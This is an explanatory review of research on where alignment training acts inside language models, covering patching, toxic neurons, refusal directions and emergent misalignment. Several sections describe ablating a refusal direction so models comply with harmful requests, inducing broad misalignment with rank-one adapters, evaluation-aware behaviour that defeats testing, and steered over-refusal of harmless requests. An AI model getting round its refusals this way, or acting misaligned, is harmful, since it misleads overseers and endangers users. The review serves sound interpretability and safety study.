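# Tracing where alignment training changes a model's internals

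## What it means to ask where training acts

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers usually train one in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and produces a model that can continue a document fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions, decline dangerous requests or admit ignorance. Alignment training then adjusts the network to behave as its developers intend. Both stages change the network's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes, and neither leaves a record of what any given change was for.

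Researchers have tried to reconstruct that record afterwards. Gradient attribution assigns scores to inputs or internal parts of a model based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Model diffing compares the weights, internal activity or output probabilities of two related models to find what training changed. Researchers hope to learn which parts of a network changed during alignment training, and whether those parts had produced the behaviour the developers wanted to change.

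From here on, the *base model* is the model before the training stage under study, and the *tuned model* is the same model after it. If a study concerns a later round of training, its base model may already be a chat assistant.

### The network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, in two steps. Leaving out a rescaling operation, the layer equations that Krishnamurthy (2026) sets out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional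 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* come to this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, and each multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and the head uses these as weights to average the values. An output matrix then maps the result back into the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, applying one matrix, then a simple nonlinear function, then another matrix. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts four weight matrices in the attention part of a layer and two in the MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into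 one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

Because the layers only add to a shared stream, a researcher can isolate, remove or replace one layer's contribution. The same design makes it hard to locate where training acted, because a change to an early layer alters the input of every later one. The later layers will then behave differently even if training did not change their weights.

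### Loss, gradient and step

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's outputs improve. In pretraining the loss is the total surprise of the model at the actual next token:

loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to compute how much to change each weight. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights, so a weight whose gradient is a hundred times larger than another's moves a hundred times as far.

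Most language models train with a different rule or a close variant of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and move the weight by

step = −α · m / √v

where α is the step size. If all of a weight's gradients were a hundred times larger, m and √v would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same. At the very first step, after a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, the ratio is the gradient divided by its own absolute value, which is plus or minus one. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by practically the same distance. Later on, a weight whose gradient keeps flipping sign from batch to batch gets smaller steps, since the flips cancel in m but not in v. Under Adam, then, how far a weight travels depends much more on how consistent its gradient was than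 on how large it was.

### Training for behaviour

Alignment training mostly takes three forms, which differ in what the loss rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example responses for the model to imitate. For a prompt x and a response y it maximizes the same kind of quantity as pretraining, restricted to the response:

maximize Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning works on responses that the model itself samples. A reward r scores each response, from a separate model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check such as a unit test. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, in which π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting point:

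maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Sampling a word is discrete, so the optimizer cannot differentiate this expression directly. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO instead raise the log-probability of sampled responses that earned more reward than expected and lower it for those that earned less. In GRPO, the expected reward is the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

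Preference optimization uses pairs or ratings of responses. Its common form is the one Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻,

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. The gradient of this loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with a weight that is larger the more wrongly the model orders the pair relative to its starting point. When training begins, π and π₀ are identical and every pair gets a weight of one half. Pairs that the model learns to separate then gradually stop contributing.

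All three objectives depend only on the model's output probabilities. They don't specify which layer should change, or whether training should remove a harmful tendency or merely add another that overrides it, so the gradient and the optimizer determine both.

The experimenter settles part of it too. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a very common way to fine-tune cheaply, which freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a small addition:

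W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, for a total of about 131,000 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288. They applied LoRA only to attention matrices and froze the MLPs, so comparing the weights before and after training would necessarily show changes only in attention. Krishnamurthy's review describes alignment in general as updating a restricted set of weights while the rest stay fixed or nearly so. That fits LoRA, but full fine-tuning can change every weight.

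Whether a change is low-rank is something one can measure, with the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into parts, each of which takes the input's component along one direction (v), scales it by s and outputs it along one direction (u). If the SVD of the weight difference (the tuned weights minus the base weights) has a few large s values and a tail of tiny ones, this indicates that training changed the matrix's action along only a few directions. A LoRA update of rank 16 can have at most 16 nonzero parts. Even a rank-1 update can change every weight, though, because a single part uvᵀ can be nonzero in every cell of the matrix.

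### Activation patching

Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish what a measured change does. In activation patching, they copy internal activations from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation at that place was sufficient to produce the Paris answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

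Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour; copying the other way tests whether they are *necessary* to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does nothing. An unchanged output may therefore mean that the patched component needed a partner, though *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, takes it as a sign that the relevant information sits elsewhere. Real models contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, attention heads that compensate when a researcher disables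 another head, and cite a case in which the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Ablation is a cruder intervention that sets an activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and zeroing an activation removes everything it contributes, including information irrelevant to the question, such as the fact that the Colosseum prompt is in English.

Patching also works between models, which makes it relevant to training. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) ran the same text through a base and a tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. He replaced the activations of one layer in the base model with the tuned model's and measured the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response. But an activation from layer 9 of the tuned model, for example, reflects whatever training did to the layers below it, so a large effect at layer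 9 does not show that training changed the weights of layer 9.

### Two weights, worked in full

A network with two weights in a row is enough to pull these ideas apart. Let

f = b · a · x

with a = 10, b = 0.1 and x = 1, so that the base model outputs 1. Training asks for 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f − 2)², which starts at 0.5.

The slope of the loss with respect to the output is f − 2 = −1. By the chain rule, the gradient is −1 × b × x = −0.1 on a and −1 × a × x = −10 on b. The gradient on b is a hundred times larger because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and a is a hundred times larger than b.

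One plain gradient step at a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.001 to a and 0.1 to b. The tuned model has a = 10.001 and b = 0.2, and its output is 2.0002, so training has worked.

Setting either a or b to zero in the tuned model makes the output 0. By that test the two weights matter equally to the output, but the base model would fail in the same way, so the test can't locate what training changed. Moving weights between the models can. The base model with the tuned b outputs 10 × 0.2 = 2, while the base model with the tuned a outputs 10.001 × 0.1 = 1.0001, so b accounts for nearly all of the change. Similarly, putting the old b back into the tuned model undoes nearly all of the change, while putting the old a back undoes almost none of it.

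Adam's first step increases both weights by 0.01, to a = 10.01 and b = 0.11, and the output rises to 1.1011. Comparing the weights before and after would show equal changes, even though the gradients differed by a factor of 100. But the base model outputs 1.1 when only b is replaced with its tuned value, and 1.001 when only a is, so b again accounts for about 99 percent of the improvement.

| | Weight a | Weight b |
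|---|---|---|
| Base value | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.1 | −10 |
| Value after a plain gradient step | 10.001 | 0.2 |
| Output of the tuned model with this weight at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the base model with only this tuned weight | 1.0001 | 2 |
| Value after a first Adam step | 10.01 | 0.11 |
| Output of the base model with only this Adam-tuned weight | 1.001 | 1.1 |

### Four questions in one

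"Where did training act?" can therefore mean at least four things, and much apparent disagreement arises when researchers answer one version of the question but report the result as an answer to another.

Asking where the gradient is large means asking which weights a particular loss is most sensitive to at one moment in training. The gradient reliably predicts the change in loss only for small steps. In the plain-gradient example, it predicts that the step will cut the loss by about 1, when the loss could fall by only 0.5. A weight whose gradient is zero can also matter later. Hu and colleagues start LoRA's matrix B at zero, which makes the gradient on matrix A exactly zero at the first step, yet every LoRA update is a product of A and B.

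To find where the weights differ after training, one subtracts the old weights from the new. The result depends on the optimizer, as the tie under Adam shows, and on which matrices the experimenter allowed to train. It also depends on the number format, because rounding can erase small changes, and on whether one measures absolute or relative change. The two Adam steps are equal in absolute terms, but b grew by 10 percent and a by 0.1 percent. Weights can also differ greatly without any change in the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that this would happen if one rotated the whole residual stream along with every matrix that interacts with it.

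A researcher can find out which parts carry the new behaviour only by intervening, for example by moving b from the tuned model to the base model. The answer holds for the prompts tested, and it can depend on whether the researcher asks which parts are sufficient to produce the behaviour or which are necessary to keep it.

*Which examples caused it?* The answer is a list of training examples, and it need not mention any part of the network. Suppose the two-weight model had also trained on the input 3 with a target of 3. The base model already outputs 3 for that input, so the example has no gradient at the first step, and deleting it would leave the tuned weights unchanged. At the next step it would matter a lot, because the tuned model now outputs about 6 for that input and the example would lower b again. An example's effect depends on when in training it arrives and on what else is in the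 data. This is part of why influence functions, the standard formula for estimating such effects from gradients, are hard to get right.

### Why an overseer would want to know

It is worth asking where training acts inside a model because the tests used to decide whether to release it cover a limited set of inputs. A model that computes 2x and a model that computes x + 1 both output 2 when x is 1, so a test at x = 1 cannot distinguish them, though at x = 10 they output 20 and 11. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines two hypotheses about a model as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they predict the same distribution over everything the evaluation can observe. No rule that uses only those observations can tell the hypotheses apart, and they may differ by any amount on interactions the evaluation leaves out. The problem gets worse if a model's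 behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, since the evaluation then changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

There is some evidence that ordinary alignment methods do produce models that score alike and differ inside. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tuned three small open models with six methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO and three relatives of DPO named KTO, SimPO and ORPO. They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation turns that another language model grades. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, began at 7.35 as a public chat model. After five of the six methods it scored between 7.28 and 7.39, which for practical purposes is no difference. (ORPO damaged it, to 5.41.)

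The methods had different effects on the models' internals. Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of two responses a dataset of AI ratings marks as preferred. KTO and GRPO tended to make the preferred and rejected responses easier to separate. DPO made them harder to separate in Qwen3-4B, and PPO and SimPO changed little. Monitoring a model through its activations might therefore be easier or harder depending on the training method, which can't be inferred from the benchmark score.

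That result calls for caution because an average over 80 turns can hide differences between models. The tuned models differed more on individual categories; on mathematics, for instance, SimPO scored 8.00 and KTO 8.90. Probing also shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information, not whether the model uses it. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

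Smaller networks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and describes two distinct procedures that both produce correct sums. Both place each number at a point on a circle. The "Clock" procedure multiplies the coordinates of two points to add their angles. The "Pizza" procedure averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average falls in, an operation that needs absolute values but no multiplication.

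Even here, how different the two are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalyses networks of both kinds and concludes that, despite low-level differences, they carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (which recovers a number from its remainders). An overseer would have to decide which level matters. Two implementations of one algorithm may be equally safe on unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor that reads particular activations could work on one and fail on the other.

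### Four views

Researchers disagree about what this work shows. Some think the change is local, and that a patient search will find the few layers or directions that training alters. Chaudhury's experiments support this view. Others think the change is spread out and varies with the training method and the model, as the results of Sinha and colleagues suggest, so a finding about one tuned model may not apply to another. A third group thinks it is more useful to explain a behaviour by the set of training examples that produced it than by a location inside the network. Sceptics of all three views reply that an attribution map, whether it highlights words, layers or training examples, proves nothing until someone shows that a different model would have produced a different map.

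## The view that alignment training changes a few identifiable places

Researchers who expect to find the effect of alignment training in a few places can point to how little training it takes. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues found in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) that models tuned on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than models tuned on 1,000. A thousand examples can hardly rebuild a network with seven billion weights. They more plausibly redirect abilities that the model acquired in pretraining, which might take only a small change. A developer who knew where the change was could inspect it directly and check that later training had left it intact.

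### Vectors that promote toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such a change in GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model that readily produces obscenities when a prompt invites them. They relied on a way of writing out what an MLP does. Each of the MLP's intermediate numbers is a neuron, and each neuron has two vectors. Its key vector k determines which inputs activate it, and its value vector v is what it adds to the residual stream when active:

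MLP(h) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · h)

where g is the MLP's nonlinear function. GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in all. Comparing a value vector with the vectors for the words in the vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely.

To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe correctly classified 94 percent of comments it had not seen. Because the probe is a direction in the residual stream, they could compare it with the value vectors, and they kept the 128 that point most nearly the same way. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer-19 vector from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts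 chosen to provoke toxic output.

They then applied DPO, using pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The weights barely changed. Throughout the network, including in the toxic value vectors, the tuned weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means an identical direction). But the activation of the toxic value vectors, m, fell because the stream now reached the toxic neurons at a slightly different angle to their key vectors and no longer activated them.

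The shift in the residual stream came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but still contributed to it because GPT2's activation function outputs a small negative number when a neuron is inactive. Multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it, and thousands of these small reversed changes added up to the shift.

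Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and makes the network bypass them. To test this, they multiplied just seven toxic key vectors by ten so that the neurons would fire more easily. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

This is good evidence that a few identifiable vectors can produce the unwanted behaviour, but poor evidence that training acted in a few places, since the weight changes were small and spread across the layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. The experiment was also biased towards the vectors they had found, because they generated the toxic half of each training pair by steering GPT2 with the same probe that had picked out those vectors. DPO was therefore training against that probe's direction. A later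 re-analysis attributes only part of the reduction in toxicity to the toxic neurons.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) makes a similar claim about neurons in larger models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). Its method ranks neurons by how much they changed, then copies the activations of the top 20,000 (2.9 to 5.7 percent of the neurons, depending on the model) from a DPO-tuned model into a model without that training. This made the recipient's answers safer. Copying 20,000 random neurons, with the same number from each layer, had significantly less effect, so the result depended on the specific neurons, not just their layers. But copying enough neurons will always restore the tuned behaviour, and safety improved gradually as the researchers copied more, so the 20,000 cut-off does not mark a clear boundary between safety neurons and the rest.

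### Few neurons, few layers and low rank

The claim that training has a local effect can mean that it affects few neurons, that it affects few layers, or that its effect has low rank, meaning that it lies along few directions. These claims are easily confused, but any of them can hold without the other two. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and in each layer 16,384 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The table shows three ways training might change the matrices that hold the value vectors.

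| Change | Layers changed | Neurons changed | Rank of each changed matrix's weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rank-one addition in every layer | 32 | up to 524,288 (all) | 1 |
| A free rewrite of one layer | 1 | up to 16,384 (3 percent) | up to 4,096 |
| New value vectors for ten neurons in every layer | 32 | 320 (0.06 percent) | up to 10 |

Changing the value vectors of ten neurons can alter a matrix along at most ten directions, so a change confined to a few neurons per layer has low rank. But a low-rank change can involve many neurons, as the rank-one addition in the table shows.

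The distinction matters in practice because someone who monitors one layer would miss most of a rank-one change that runs through all 32. An SVD of the weight difference would expose that change but might show nothing unusual about an unrestricted change to one layer. Each claim can also be about weights or activations. In GPT2, a few neurons' activations produced much of the toxicity, but DPO changed weights throughout the model.

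### The middle layers

*Alignment is Localized* addresses the claim about layers. Chaudhury patched activations from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time for all 16 layers, using 80 pairs of responses from a human-preference dataset that Anthropic released. The base model's preference for the better response rose most when he patched the middle layers. Patching in random noise had almost no effect, and the preference rose gradually as he blended in more of the tuned activations.

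He then tested which layers predict the gain from patching. For each pair of responses, he measured how far apart the two models' activations were at every layer. He fitted these distances to the gain using LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and so sets many to zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. In another test, he used SVD to reduce the tuned activations to their four largest components. Patching in only those gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is "directional, sparse, and ultimately localized within a mid-layer bottleneck".

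The regression supports this view less than it appears to. Layer 8's coefficient is −0.18, so the further apart the models were at layer 8, the less patching helped. We would expect the opposite if layer 8 held the alignment signal, and Chaudhury does not explain the negative sign. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and discard the others. Distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated, since each layer passes on the stream it received. The single coefficient at layer 8 is therefore compatible with similar changes at layers 7 and 9.

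The four-component result is for layer 9, not layer 8. The paper's text puts the variance these components retain at about 15 percent, but its table gives 0.986. If the table is right, the reduced patch was almost identical to the full one, so similar effects would be expected. The SVD was also computed on the tuned model's activations, not on their difference from the base model's. It can show that the layer's activity is low-rank, but the base model's activity might be just as low-rank.

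Chaudhury's patching in the other direction is stronger evidence against a bottleneck. Putting base activations into the tuned model's middle layers made little difference. If the tuned model's preferences had to pass through those layers, overwriting them should have removed the preferences. Chaudhury takes the result to mean that alignment information flows one way, but it suggests instead that the tuned model's later layers can produce the preference without the middle ones.

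The abstract presents the experiment as a study of preference tuning, but the methods section describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning. If the methods section is correct, the experiment involved no preference optimization. It used only one pair of small models and 80 pairs of responses, so its results are best read as a suggestion about where to look.

Harada and colleagues found much broader evidence that the middle layers matter in SFT. They trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly seven billion weights each, using ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. For each layer, they correlated the size of the weight change with the tuned model's average improvement on benchmarks. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the correlation with improvement peaked about 60 percent of the way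 through the network. This pattern held across the base models. From the same depth onwards, the tuned models' representations of text also varied along more dimensions than the base models' did.

This pattern is a reason not to assume that the biggest change is the important one, but it is still a correlation. A dataset that suits a model might both raise its scores and change its middle layers, without the change in those layers causing the improvement. The benchmarks mostly measured knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, so the finding may not apply to refusals or honesty.

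Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained only the middle layers. The seven-billion-weight model OLMo2 then scored 37.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28 percent after ordinary LoRA on all layers. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers made performance worse. They conclude that effective alignment is "architecturally localized rather than distributed".

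Their middle, however, covers most of the model, from 20 to 80 percent of its depth. The experiment also tested where training works best when a researcher confines it to part of the model, not where unconfined training makes the largest changes. When Zhao and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after ordinary SFT, they found the largest changes to the attention weights in the top layers, as Harada and colleagues had found for weights in general.

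The same mismatch appears when researchers look for the parts a tuned model uses, since it can rely on a few places that are not where it changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models, the largest with seven billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, then confirmed by patching that the top-ranked connections mattered far more than random ones. The components in the top 400 connections preserved at least 90 percent of performance and clustered in particular layers. These were mostly different from the layers whose attention patterns and representations had changed most.

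### A direction for refusal

The evidence on refusal covers more models than any other evidence for this view. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave a single direction in the residual stream. The direction was necessary for refusal, because erasing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. It was also sufficient, because adding it made them refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

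This is a claim about low rank in activations, not about few layers, since Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token position. The experiment also doesn't identify what training changed, because they compared harmful with harmless prompts inside finished chat models rather than comparing a chat model with its base model. The direction might have existed before safety training, which may only have strengthened its connection to the words of a refusal.

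Later work has found more than one direction. *Minionese (2026)*, a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in activation space, any of which can control refusal. Another team found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, and showed that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies.

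In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the view that refusal depends on one direction with the view that it depends on many. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to questions too incomplete to answer and requests for abilities the model lacks. In a Gemma model, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

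Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. If several mechanisms feed into one decision to refuse, pushing on that decision through any of them will work. Being able to steer a behaviour with a single direction is therefore weak evidence about how many mechanisms produce it.

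### Misalignment from a rank-one change

If one direction can control a behaviour, training along one direction might be enough to create it. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest update that LoRA allows. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which sharply raised the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions.

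*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also describes causal evidence from Soligo and colleagues, who took a direction from a model with a rank-one adapter and used it to steer the original model. They also ablated the direction in that tuned model and in two others tuned from the same original. In this case, a weight change known to be tiny has a matching direction in the activations.

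What the adapter learns is less certain. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe advice reversed the misalignment, and that the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden turns in the adapter's direction during training, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

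Even when changing one layer is enough to produce a behaviour, that layer may not be the only one that works. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a blog post from June 2025, describes training LoRA adapters of ranks 4 and 32 on one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. Training either layer 21 or layer 41 alone produced strong misalignment, while training layer 51 produced almost none. A single direction within a layer was not enough to fully reproduce the adapters' effect. A steering vector extracted from the rank-32 adapters matched their degree of misalignment only when it was strong enough to make the model less coherent.

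Low rank may be part of the cause of broad misalignment. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggested that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training makes the whole model worse instead. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around rank 50. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, misalignment was instead highest at rank 1, at 10.4 percent of answers, and fell to 5.1 percent at rank 32, 1.3 percent at rank 64 and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. The figure for each rank comes from a single run, and the peak at rank 1 did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions.

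Full fine-tuning can still cause broad misalignment when the data are openly harmful. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 19 percent of its answers were misaligned. So the phenomenon isn't an artefact of LoRA. But using a rank-one adapter guarantees that the weight change will be rank-one, and in some settings it also makes misalignment more likely. The rank-one result shows that so small a change can misalign a model, but leaves open whether ordinary training, in which every weight is free to change, makes a change of that kind.

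*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this view. It identifies a small set of directions in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding activity along them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. But removing the same directions from the gradient, so that training could not write to them directly, had no effect. The results come from one model, in which misalignment was generally weak. They suggest that a behaviour can depend on a few directions in the activations even when training can produce it by changing the weights in other ways.

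## The view that the change is spread out and varies with method and model

Some researchers argue that alignment training works through many small adjustments, so no short list of layers or neurons accounts for the result. They also argue that the pattern of change depends on the training method and the model. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, training might change only one layer in each model, but which layer could differ between models.

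### Most of the toxicity reduction lies outside the toxic neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues re-examined one of the best cases for locality, the toxic neurons of GPT2-medium. The team included Andrew Lee, who led the original study. They ran DPO on GPT2-medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, then measured how much of the fall in toxicity the toxic neurons explain.

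To test whether DPO reduces toxicity mainly by quieting toxic neurons, researchers picked the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors point most nearly in the direction of a toxicity probe. They set those neurons in the base model to their average activation after DPO and left everything else unchanged. In GPT2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of the reduction. The share was 16.5 percent in Mistral, 3.1 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma, all lower than in GPT2, the model used in the original study.

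The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by amplifying seven neurons, but this does not show that DPO had removed it by silencing them.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by how much less it wrote along the toxic direction w after training:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w

Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. Toxicity fell overall because the decreases outweighed the increases. The change in a neuron's activation was almost uncorrelated with how closely its value vector matched the toxic direction (correlations of 0.001 to 0.004). A bias this slight can still add up over the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama, but inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

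They then sorted the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Copying the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the base model lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama (0.278, against 0.241 with DPO) and Gemma (0.260 against 0.245).

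That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The four groups cover every combination of the two signs, so together they contain every neuron whose contribution fell, more than half of the MLP neurons. If the probe measures toxicity at all, copying only the changes that lower its score should make the model less toxic.

A second experiment avoids the problem because it uses no information about what DPO did. Yang and colleagues shifted the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, in whichever direction would reduce toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO, with some loss on a measure of text quality. Many tiny shifts can therefore produce the effect, though DPO may not produce it that way.

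Their map also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT2, they also split it into three directions, corresponding roughly to swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so whether a neuron counts as toxic depends on the kind of toxicity.

Some of the spread may come from the optimizer. The DPO runs used RMSprop, which, like Adam, moves weights with small gradients about as far as weights with large ones, whatever the training data. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small disruptions anywhere in the network might undo the safety change because it is spread so thinly.

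### Counting changed weights

Of the studies supporting this view, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widespread change. It compares Qwen3-14B with three versions tuned on mathematics problems. Two were trained with SFT on a larger model's solutions, one with long written-out reasoning and one without, and the third with RL using GRPO. Training changed about 98 percent of the weights in every version (97.83, 97.80 and 97.81 percent), but the versions behaved differently. The RL version kept a more even range of skills, while SFT improved some skills and weakened others. Bai and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than how many weights it changes.

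The count may not be reliable. The same table lists 1.44 billion changed weights, which is about a tenth of a 14-billion-weight model. The total size of the change differs by less than 2 percent across the three versions, although the learning rate for SFT was fifty times the rate for RL. The share of changed weights in the normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream, is 55.23 percent in all three. One guess is that all three models were compared with a checkpoint other than the one they were trained from. That would produce similar figures because the difference between the two checkpoints would be much larger than the changes made by each method.

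These findings also conflict with other work. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL changed fewer weights than SFT when both were stored in bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of RL's apparent sparsity to rounding that hides very small updates.

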